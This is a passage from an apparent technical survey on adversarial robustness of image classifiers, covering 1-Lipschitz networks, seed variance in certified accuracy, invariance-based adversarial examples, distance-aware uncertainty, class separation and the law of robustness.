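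On CIFAR-10, training data seems to limit certified accuracy more than network size does. Without extra images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. When they added generated images to the training data, the larger network's certified accuracy rose to 54.9% at 108/255 and by 6 points at 36/255. The 6-point gain is ten times the smaller LipNeXt's lead over BRONet without extra data.

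### How much depends on the random seed

Small differences between methods may also be due to chance, because training starts from random weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much this affects certified accuracy. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed. They then used a program called a verifier to try to prove, for the same 100 images on each network, that no change within a given radius alters the network's answer.

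The networks had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Certified accuracy varied less on a task of detecting frost in photographs of Mars, with standard deviations between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the radius.

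Le and Cao compared this variation with the improvements claimed in 11 papers, including 2.7 points for Lai and colleagues and 8 points for LipNeXt. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

This conclusion is too strong for 1-Lipschitz networks. Le and Cao tested ordinary networks, whose training did not limit how much they stretched distances, so the amount of stretching could vary between seeds. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, and images it did not finish counted as uncertified. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the limit on stretching is the same for every seed, and the certificate takes one pass through the network. Certified accuracy should therefore vary less between seeds, but measuring how much less would require repeated training runs. Until researchers publish such runs, LipNeXt's 0.6-point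 lead over BRONet at a similar size is too small to establish that LipNeXt is better.

### Why a classifier can't be a pure isometry

In flat space, a network built only from orthogonal layers would be a linear classifier, because the product of orthogonal matrices is itself an orthogonal matrix. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds* (Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the equivalent in curved space. A Hadamard manifold is a space without holes in which straight paths from the same point spread apart at least as fast as on a flat surface. The paper's classification experiments used one example, the hyperbolic plane.

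In the first task, one class filled a disc and the other a ring around it. Murari and colleagues trained three kinds of network. The first could only apply isometries before assigning each point to the nearer of two learned reference points, one for each class. The second added 1-Lipschitz layers that can shrink distances, and the third was an unconstrained residual network. The isometric network averaged about 60.8% accuracy, while the other two were nearly perfect.

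The isometric network failed because it can move the disc and ring but can't change their shape. The boundary between the classes, made up of the points equally far from both reference points, is therefore a straight line, which can't separate a disc from the ring around it. The best line puts most of the disc on one side and part of the ring on the other. If the two classes have equal numbers of points, this gives about 61% accuracy, so the network did about as well as any isometric network could.

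Folding can separate the two classes without stretching anything. On a flat sheet of paper, three folds through the centre of the disc turn the figure into a narrow wedge, with the disc at the tip and the ring further out. If the gap between them is wide enough, one straight cut then separates them. Each fold preserves distances between points on the same side of the crease but brings together points that were far apart. MaxMin and the absolute value do the same inside a 1-Lipschitz network. The layers that Murari and colleagues added work similarly. In flat space, the simplest of them moves points on one side of a line towards it. Depending on the step size, the points stop short of the line, land on it or cross to their mirror-image positions.

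Limiting the stretch made little difference to robustness on this task. Murari and colleagues attacked each test point with 200 steps of PGD from 20 starting points, at hyperbolic distances of up to 0.4. Averaged over these distances, robust accuracy was 88.6% for the 1-Lipschitz network and 88.2% for the unconstrained one. A perfect circular boundary would have scored 90.0%.

In the other task, the 12 classes lay in separate sectors around the centre, and the isometric network did about as well as the one that could also shrink distances. Both had an accuracy of about 88.7% without an attack and about 62.6% at the largest attack distance. The unconstrained network fell from 92.7% to 38.7%. The data were artificial and two-dimensional, and each result comes from only three seeds. Still, an isometry was enough when straight cuts could separate the classes, and the limit on stretching gave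 both constrained networks the same advantage under attack.

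## When a network ignores changes that matter: excessive invariance

An isometry can neither shrink nor stretch distances. Limiting how much a network shrinks distances ought to prevent it from giving the same answer when an image's correct label changes, which is the opposite of the error in an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, called an image that causes this error an invariance-based adversarial example. They showed that such images exist even for a network that loses no information before its final classification step.

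### Changing the image but not the scores

An ordinary network discards information at many layers, so it is hard to work out which images lead to a given set of scores. Jacobsen and colleagues built the fully invertible RevNet, a network whose input can be recovered exactly from its outputs. It has as many outputs as inputs. With ten classes, ten of the outputs are the logits, and the classifier ignores the others, which the researchers call nuisance variables. On ImageNet, the network got 29.5% of the images wrong, close to the error rates of two standard networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

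Because the network is invertible, two images are enough to construct an attack:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Put the two sets of numbers together and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image has exactly the same logits as A, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like B. An image of almost anything could therefore receive the scores of almost any other image for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A ResNet152, which isn't invertible, had the same fault. Jacobsen and colleagues tested it by adjusting the pixels of one image over 3,000 steps until its logits approximately matched those of another.

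Even perfectly isometric features wouldn't prevent excessive invariance. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b. The network's features are a and b, and its only score is a. The features preserve every distance, yet the images (1, 0) and (1, 10) get the same score. If b affects the correct label, the network makes mistakes that no lower limit on feature distances can rule out.

These attacks put no limit on the size of the change, so they reveal little about small balls. Without a limit, the same image can also count as both kinds of adversarial example. If it has the same correct label as B but the network gives it the same answer as A, it is an invariance example relative to A and an ordinary adversarial example relative to B. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses this symmetry to search for both kinds with one method, which it applies to an ordinary and an adversarially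 trained ResNet50. The method searches for invariances by moving an image as far as possible in a chosen layer while keeping one unit's response steady. It searches for ordinary adversarial examples by keeping the image close while changing the response as much as possible.

### A loss that removes the label from the unused outputs

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Minimizing this loss trains the logits to predict the label, but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence in the image. On MNIST, they trained a second classifier on only the nuisance variables, which are the outputs that the network doesn't use to classify. Its test error was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the logits, so the unused outputs were at least as informative about the label as the logits.

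The alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss, trains the second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while training the network to make that impossible. Another term encourages the nuisance variables to be independent of the logits. With this loss, the error of the logits was 0.38%, and the second classifier's error rose to 27.7%. Combining the logits of one digit with the nuisance variables of another now changed the style of the digit but not which digit it was.

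According to a theorem in the paper, the logits keep all the information about the label when the data change, provided that the nuisance variables contain none of it and the change meets two further conditions. The trained network didn't meet the first condition, because a classifier using the nuisance variables had an error of 27.7%, compared with about 90% for guessing among ten digits.

In a harder test, Jacobsen and colleagues added an easy clue to the MNIST training images, either a single pixel whose position gave away the digit or a background texture matched to the digit. In the test images, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

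| Training | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38 percentage points over an ordinary ResNet. On the same invertible network, switching to the new loss reduced the error by 22 and 14 points. These improvements are not evidence for isometry, because the loss controls information and not distance. A network could shrink an important feature a thousandfold without losing any information about the label.

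### Changing the correct label within the radius

An attacker may also change an input's correct label without leaving the ball that a defence is meant to protect. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to be robust within such balls were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used human judges to examine this effect on MNIST.

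Their l-infinity attack starts with a test digit and training images of a different digit. It shifts, rotates, slants and resizes the training images slightly, and picks the version closest to the test digit. It then moves every pixel of the test digit towards that version by up to the radius. With a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4, and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6. A second attack limits the number of changed pixels instead, and its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. Neither attack uses the network under test. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand.

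Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 55% | not listed |
| l-infinity radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several networks on the automatically altered images whose human label had changed. At a radius of 0.3, an undefended network assigned the new human label to 33% of them, while a network trained on PGD examples of that radius assigned it to none. At 0.4, the undefended network assigned the new label to 51%, and the PGD-trained network, now beyond its training radius, to 16%. These percentages come from only about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, but the pattern held across a series of networks, where training with a larger radius led to fewer matches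 with the human labels.

The attack also exposed a weakness in a certified defence. A 2019 network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answer matched the original label for 96 and the label people gave for 63. People had given 37 of the images a new label, so a network that never changed its answer would have matched them about as often. On the images altered by hand, the network matched people's labels only 12% of the time.

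The certificate's proof is correct, but the usual assumption that the true label stays the same throughout the ball is often false on MNIST at a radius of 0.4.

For colour photographs, the known changes that alter the correct label are larger than the usual test radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 studies in which changes of 25 brightness levels reliably fooled people and changes of 32 levels turned one class into another. The common test radius for CIFAR-10 is about eight levels. They also replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an l2 length of 19. The certified ImageNet results for 1-Lipschitz networks use radii of 1 or less. Smaller changes could still alter the correct label if the image is ambiguous or the object is very small.

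### When two classes are closer together than the radius

A small example shows how the choice of radius causes these errors. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b. A person calls it a cat if a is below 0.1 and a lorry otherwise, whatever the value of b. The test set contains a cat at (0, 0) and a lorry at (0.2, 0).

With an l2 radius of 0.3, no classifier can be robust and correct on both images. To be robust on the cat, it must label every image within 0.3 of it "cat", including the lorry. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%. If the lorry is missing from the test set, a classifier that outputs "cat" throughout the ball has a robust accuracy of 100%, even though it misclassifies the lorry. MNIST is closer to this second case because its digits are clean and centred, so images like the altered ones rarely appear in it.

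Reducing the radius to 0.05 removes the conflict but protects against fewer changes. A classifier that labels an image "lorry" when a + 0.3b is above 0.1 is correct throughout both small balls. But it also labels (0, 0.5) a lorry, because the sum there is 0.15, although a person would call that image a cat.

Tramèr and colleagues make this argument for any distance that is misaligned with human labels, meaning that an image can be farther from another image of its own class than from an image of a different class. Here the first cat is farther from the cat at (0, 0.5) than from the lorry. Requiring the classifier to give the same label to everything within a radius of more than 0.5 around the first cat would include the second cat, but it would also force the classifier to mislabel the lorry. A radius below 0.1, the distance at which the correct label first changes, would avoid that error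 but would not include the second cat.

Too large a radius forces one kind of error, while a small radius only allows the other. In the example, a classifier that uses only a, with the threshold at 0.1, is correct on every image. The argument therefore proves that robustness in a norm ball can't be the only goal, because no choice of radius prevents both errors, but it doesn't prove that every classifier must make one of them.

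Choosing a better distance is as hard as classification. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a program could label any image correctly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest. Wang, Gao and Qi met the same obstacle with the oracle's distance.

Tramèr and colleagues also show how a classifier can be too robust and still score well. In their model, the correct label depends on a feature that is either 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, either 1 or −1, nearly always matches the label in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands any l-infinity change below 1, even though a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the correct label. When the researchers trained networks on shifted and rotated digits to discourage such shortcuts,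 the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### How a residual layer limits shrinking

The shrinking of distances is easiest to limit in a residual layer, which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor α < 1. If two inputs are D apart, their corrections differ by at most αD, so the outputs are between (1 − α)D and (1 + α)D apart. Ten such layers with α = 0.1 keep every distance between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 times its original size.

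Such a layer never sends two inputs to the same output, so it is invertible. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) recover the input x from the output y by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x). Each round reduces the error to at most α times its previous size.

To keep α below 1, Behrmann and colleagues use spectral normalisation. During training, they estimate the largest stretch factor of each weight matrix in g and, if the estimate is above a chosen limit c, scale the matrix down so that the estimate equals c. The estimate can be slightly too low, so they calculate the exact factors after training to check that the limit holds. Their networks classified MNIST and CIFAR images about as accurately as ordinary residual networks.

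An invertible network can still be far from an isometry. With α = 0.9, ten layers can shrink a distance to a ten-billionth of its original size or stretch it 613 times. Lowering α brings the layers closer to an isometry but leaves them less able to change their input. At α = 0, each layer can only shift all its inputs by the same amount. Behrmann and colleagues suggest that their networks might be useful against invariance attacks. But the lower limit on distances applies only to the features, and the final step, which turns the features into ten scores, can still discard whatever distinguishes two classes.

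### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Distance-preserving features are more clearly useful for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. Without a lower limit on the distance between the features of different inputs, a network can give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, a failure that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) and other papers call feature collapse. Any method that uses only the features then can't tell the two images apart.

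Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combined spectrally normalised residual layers with a distance-based output layer. Their method, SNGP, calculates the similarity of two images whose features are t apart as exp(−t²/2), and its predictions become less certain when an image isn't similar to any training image. If an unfamiliar image is at distance 3 from the only training image, and the distance between features is at least 0.35 times the distance between images, then the features are at least 1.05 apart and the similarity is at most 0.58. Without that lower limit, the similarity could be 1, the same as for two identical images.

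The table shows how well each method separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One set of unfamiliar images consisted of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers unfamiliar | Trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar | Trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
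| Distance-based output only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.746 |
| SNGP, with both | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

SNGP had the best score in all three tests, and its ordinary accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the standard network's. Adding spectral normalisation to the distance-based output improved the score each time. But spectral normalisation limits both stretching and shrinking, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from limiting shrinking.

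Later work gives reasons to doubt that stricter distance preservation is better. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of the constraint in several methods and found no strong link with how well the methods estimated uncertainty. They suspect that l2 distances between images have little meaning. They also measured how well each method's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. SNGP scored 0.833, an ordinary network 0.782 and an ensemble 0.850, but another method with spectral normalisation scored only 0.673. They report that SNGP consistently beat the ordinary network, but on simulated driving scenes SNGP scored 0.853 and the ordinary network 0.854.

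The constraint also may not be the main reason these networks avoid feature collapse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the improvement to the residual connections. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) finds that residual networks preserve distances only approximately, and only for the slowly varying patterns in an image. This held on natural images even when the researchers set the limit c above 1, where the proof of a lower limit no longer applies.

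Some newer methods let the designer choose the two limits separately. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both into the network. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) uses a penalty instead, and reports that overly tight limits reduced the network's flexibility and worsened its uncertainty estimates. This counts against aiming for an isometry, where both limits would equal 1. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the constraint by estimating uncertainty from the features of an already trained network.

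### Why distance to the training data doesn't reveal an attack

Liu and colleagues argue that the upper limit protects a network from meaningless pixel changes, while the lower limit keeps it from ignoring meaningful ones. Their CIFAR comparisons used unfamiliar images and common corruptions, so good scores are not evidence of robustness to attacks.

A detector of unfamiliar images also has little change to detect when an attack is small. Moving an image by an l2 distance of 0.14 changes its distance to any training image by at most 0.14. In the ten-layer network with α = 0.1, the features move by at most 0.36. A later paper on SNGP, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary as equally important for measuring uncertainty. An adversarial example can be close to both,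 and limiting how much the network can shrink distances doesn't move the boundary any farther away.

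## Can an accurate classifier be smooth around every input?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Robust networks usually classify unaltered photographs less accurately than ordinary networks do, and some researchers have concluded that this trade-off is inevitable. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in standard image collections. They proved that classes this far apart allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and smooth around every image, meaning that its local Lipschitz constant is small.

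### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues call a data set r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. The balls of radius r around two such images don't overlap, so one classifier can give every point in each ball the correct label of the image at its center. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, and the table shows the smallest distances. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet.

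| Data set | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The distances need to be at least twice the attack radius. All of them are, though SVHN exceeds this minimum by a factor of only 1.5. These figures exclude a handful of training images, including one that appears twice in SVHN, labelled 1 in one place and 5 in the other.

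Much of this separation does not depend on the classes. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the distance needed. A classifier could therefore be accurate and robust on these images even if their labels were meaningless. This is because two different photographs almost always differ strongly in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values, which is enough to put them far apart in the l-infinity norm.

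The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Tramèr and colleagues altered some MNIST digits so that people labelled them differently, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3, so digits of different classes can be much closer together than 0.737.

### A classifier made of distances

The proof uses a simple classifier whose score for each class is the distance from the input x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score.

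1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.
2. A cat has a score of 0 for "cat". Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2.
3. A change shorter than r moves each score by less than 1. The score for "cat" stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer is still "cat".

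With the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, r is 0.106 and the Lipschitz constant is about 9.4. An attack with a radius of 0.031 can raise the correct class's score to at most 0.29 and lower the other scores to no less than 1.71.

The first step holds everywhere, so the limit on stretching is global as well as local. The proof does not limit how much the classifier can shrink distances. If the classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can keep its scores constant within radius r of every cat and change them only in the gaps between classes. Its local Lipschitz constant around each cat is then 0, whereas an isometry would preserve distances there.

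The main difficulty is that this classifier must be built from every possible member of each class. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can fail on new images even when the classes are well separated. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave a clear example in which the two classes are spheres with the same centre in a high-dimensional space. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1 and 1.3, so the classes are 0.3 apart everywhere. A classifier built from both complete spheres only has to check whether an input is more than 1.15 from the centre.

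A nearest-neighbour classifier does much worse because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.3 × √2 = 1.84 apart, but a random outer point is only about √(1.3² + 1²) = 1.64 from a random inner one. The nearest training point to a new outer point is therefore usually on the inner sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out.

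Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary network designs can represent a robust and accurate classifier by training networks on data that included the test images. The networks reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on the test images of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. This shows that such networks exist for these images, but not that training can find them without seeing the test set. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* called the theoretical results "fairly restrictive".

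### How smooth trained networks are

To see how close real training comes to this ideal, Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants of networks trained in several ways. For each test image, they searched the ball around it for the point with the highest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios across images. They summed the changes in all the outputs and measured the input change in the l-infinity norm. The search can miss the steepest change, so the true constants may be higher.

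The table gives robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at the usual radii. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for an image and for an attacked copy of it. The TRADES weight sets the strength of this penalty.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant | Restricted ImageNet accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
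|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Loss gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| Local non-linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

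The more robust networks are mostly the smoother ones, but there are clear exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and TRADES with weight 1 gave almost the same Lipschitz constant, yet TRADES had twice the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the same TRADES setting had more than twice the gradient penalty's Lipschitz constant, but its robust accuracy was still 18 points higher. This is probably because these constants don't take the margin into account.

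On MNIST, the trade-off nearly disappeared. The larger of two networks had 99.6% accuracy and 98.7% robust accuracy when trained with TRADES, compared with 99.5% and 86.0% with ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 to poor generalisation. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 93.5% on the training images, close to the theoretical ideal, but only 43.5% on the test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and emphasises the amount of training data. That emphasis is consistent with the large gains that 1-Lipschitz networks made with generated images.

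To improve generalisation, Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES at weight 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Most of the narrowing came from a 12-point fall in robust training accuracy, and robust test accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. With adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered robust test accuracy and made the network less smooth.

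Each result comes from a single training run. A stronger attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn, mostly lowered robust accuracy by 1 to 5 points and left the overall pattern the same.

Yang and colleagues also respond to an earlier theoretical example by Tsipras and others, in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One feature usually matches the label, and each of the others is a noisy number centred on r for one class and −r for the other. An attacker who can change every feature by 2r can make the noisy features of one class look like those of the other. But the classes in this example overlap, and the attack exceeds r, which is half the distance between their centres. Attacks on images are usually well below r.

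### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

A robust classifier is possible when the classes are separated, but even a classifier that rarely makes errors can have one close to almost every input. *Adversarial Spheres* proves this for points spread evenly over a sphere. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a single cap, which is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

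On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. If a classifier gets 1% of the points wrong and those errors form a single cap, the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at 0.042. A typical point is therefore only about 0.042 from the nearest error, although two random points are about 1.4 apart. Any other arrangement of the errors would make the average distance to the nearest error smaller.

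Reducing the error rate raises the limit on the average distance very slowly. At one error in a million, the average distance can be at most about 0.086. For it to reach 0.15, half the gap between the two spheres, the error rate would have to be below about one in 10^16. Some of the networks in the experiments had error rates too low to measure with a million random samples, but those rates would still be far above this threshold.

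This result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding, because the classifier that checks an input's length makes no errors. The result shows that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to robustness on such data, but it assumes that the inputs cover the sphere evenly, which photographs don't.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a related limit for classes spread over a sphere. It applies to any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. In n dimensions, the share of that class that is classified correctly and has no change of answer within a distance ε is at most

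V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)·ε²/2).

Here V is the highest density of the class divided by the density of a uniform distribution over the whole sphere. If two classes each fill half the sphere evenly, V is 2. In that case, with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, fewer than three points in ten million are safe.

Many of the changes that alter the classifier's answer here, though, also alter the correct label. If the sign of one coordinate determines the class, for example, a change of 0.1 easily moves a point into the other class, because a coordinate is typically about 0.018 in size. Shafahi and colleagues count any change away from the original class as adversarial, so even a perfect classifier would fail by their definition.

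### Why the limit is hard to apply to photographs

The bound also becomes useless when a class is concentrated in a small part of the space. In the sphere example, this happens once V exceeds about 7 million. A class confined to the part of the sphere where one coordinate is above 0.093 already exceeds that threshold.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in a high-dimensional cube. Suppose every pixel in a class of 32 by 32 colour images used only half the possible range. The density of the class would then be at least 2^3,072 times that of images spread evenly over the cube. The bound would imply nothing about l2 changes shorter than about 18.4, which is over ten times the 1.7 that the usual l-infinity attack allows. Nobody can calculate the limit for photographs because their true density is unknown.

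Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having many pixels isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. This multiplies the l2 norm of an image by b, and does the same to any change copied in this way. They proved that the best possible robustness grows by the same factor, so the enlarged digits are fundamentally no harder to protect.

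Ordinary training nevertheless produced more fragile networks on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in training. With adversarial training, the results scaled roughly as the theory predicts. The researchers then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the variety of the images affects vulnerability more than their size does.

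### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to be both accurate and smooth. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that a network needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit it at all. If a network with p parameters fits n data points with noisy labels more closely than the noise level, and each input has d numbers, then its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p).

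Concentration on a sphere explains the formula, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L has almost the same value nearly everywhere on the sphere. Its typical deviation is only about L/√d.
2. The chance that a given function matches a random label is therefore about exp(−d/L²), and the chance that it matches all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²).
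3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², so L must be at least √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If the images had noisy labels and met the law's other assumptions, the formula would give:

| Parameters | Smallest Lipschitz constant, up to a constant factor |
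|---|---|
| 50,000, one per image | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 64 million, as in the smaller LipNeXt | 1.5 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The distance classifier fits this pattern. Storing all the CIFAR-10 training images takes 154 million numbers, just enough for the law to allow a constant of about 1.

The law assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that smooth functions of the inputs concentrate about as strongly as they do on a high-dimensional sphere. Photographs may not meet this condition. The law also assumes that the parameters aren't extremely large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that, for general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), researchers have extended the law to common classification losses and found a weaker limit of order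 n^(1/d) for general data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the weaker limit barely depends on the number of images.

The law only sets a minimum, even where it applies. A larger network can be smooth, but training may still produce a steep one. A large Lipschitz constant also means only that the network is steep somewhere, not necessarily near an image.

### Networks with random weights

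Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) made this last point about the law of robustness in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They also proved that a ReLU network with random weights and a single output is very likely to have an adversarial example close to any given input.

The simplest case is a linear function, which multiplies each input number by a random weight and adds up the results. In d dimensions, the weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the input, so the output is typically only about 1/√d of the product of their lengths. But moving the input along the weight vector changes the output at a rate equal to the full length of that vector, so a move of about 1/√d of the input's own length is enough to change the output's sign. This is 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

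A random ReLU network isn't linear, but Bartlett and colleagues show that its gradient hardly changes in a fairly large ball around the input. A single step along the gradient therefore changes the sign of the output. The step is still proportional to 1/√d, with a factor that grows with the number of layers. Earlier work with Bubeck proved this for two layers, and the new theorem covers any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. The depth limit matters because a sufficiently deep random network can be almost constant, which rules out adversarial examples.

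Giryes and colleagues showed that random layers roughly preserve the distances between natural images. These networks are still fragile because their scores are too small compared with the slope.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the result to convolutional networks with a different argument. If the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, choosing them at random has the same effect as fixing the network and rotating the input at random. The network's output is positive for a substantial share of these rotations and negative for another substantial share. In high dimensions, nearly every rotation is close to both groups, so a small change to the input can flip the output's sign.

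This bound is much less useful for images. It depends on how many numbers the network receives at each position, which must be even, and a colour photograph has only three. It does apply to a fully connected network that takes all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at once and uses a symmetric function such as tanh. For such a network, it guarantees a 98% chance that an adversarial example exists within a distance of 22% of the image's length as a vector. Typical attacks change the image far less, though closer adversarial examples may exist.

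Daniely's proof shows that an adversarial example exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats existence and ease of finding as separate questions, since an error can be close to an input and still hard for a given attack to find.

The theorems about random networks do cover photographs, because they hold for almost any fixed input. But they apply only to untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be fragile for the same reason.

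### Do networks assign classes to too many images?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a more recent explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network would confidently assign to that class, including those that look like noise. They argue that this manifold has far more dimensions than the set of images a person would put in the class, and therefore fills so much of the space that every image is close to it.

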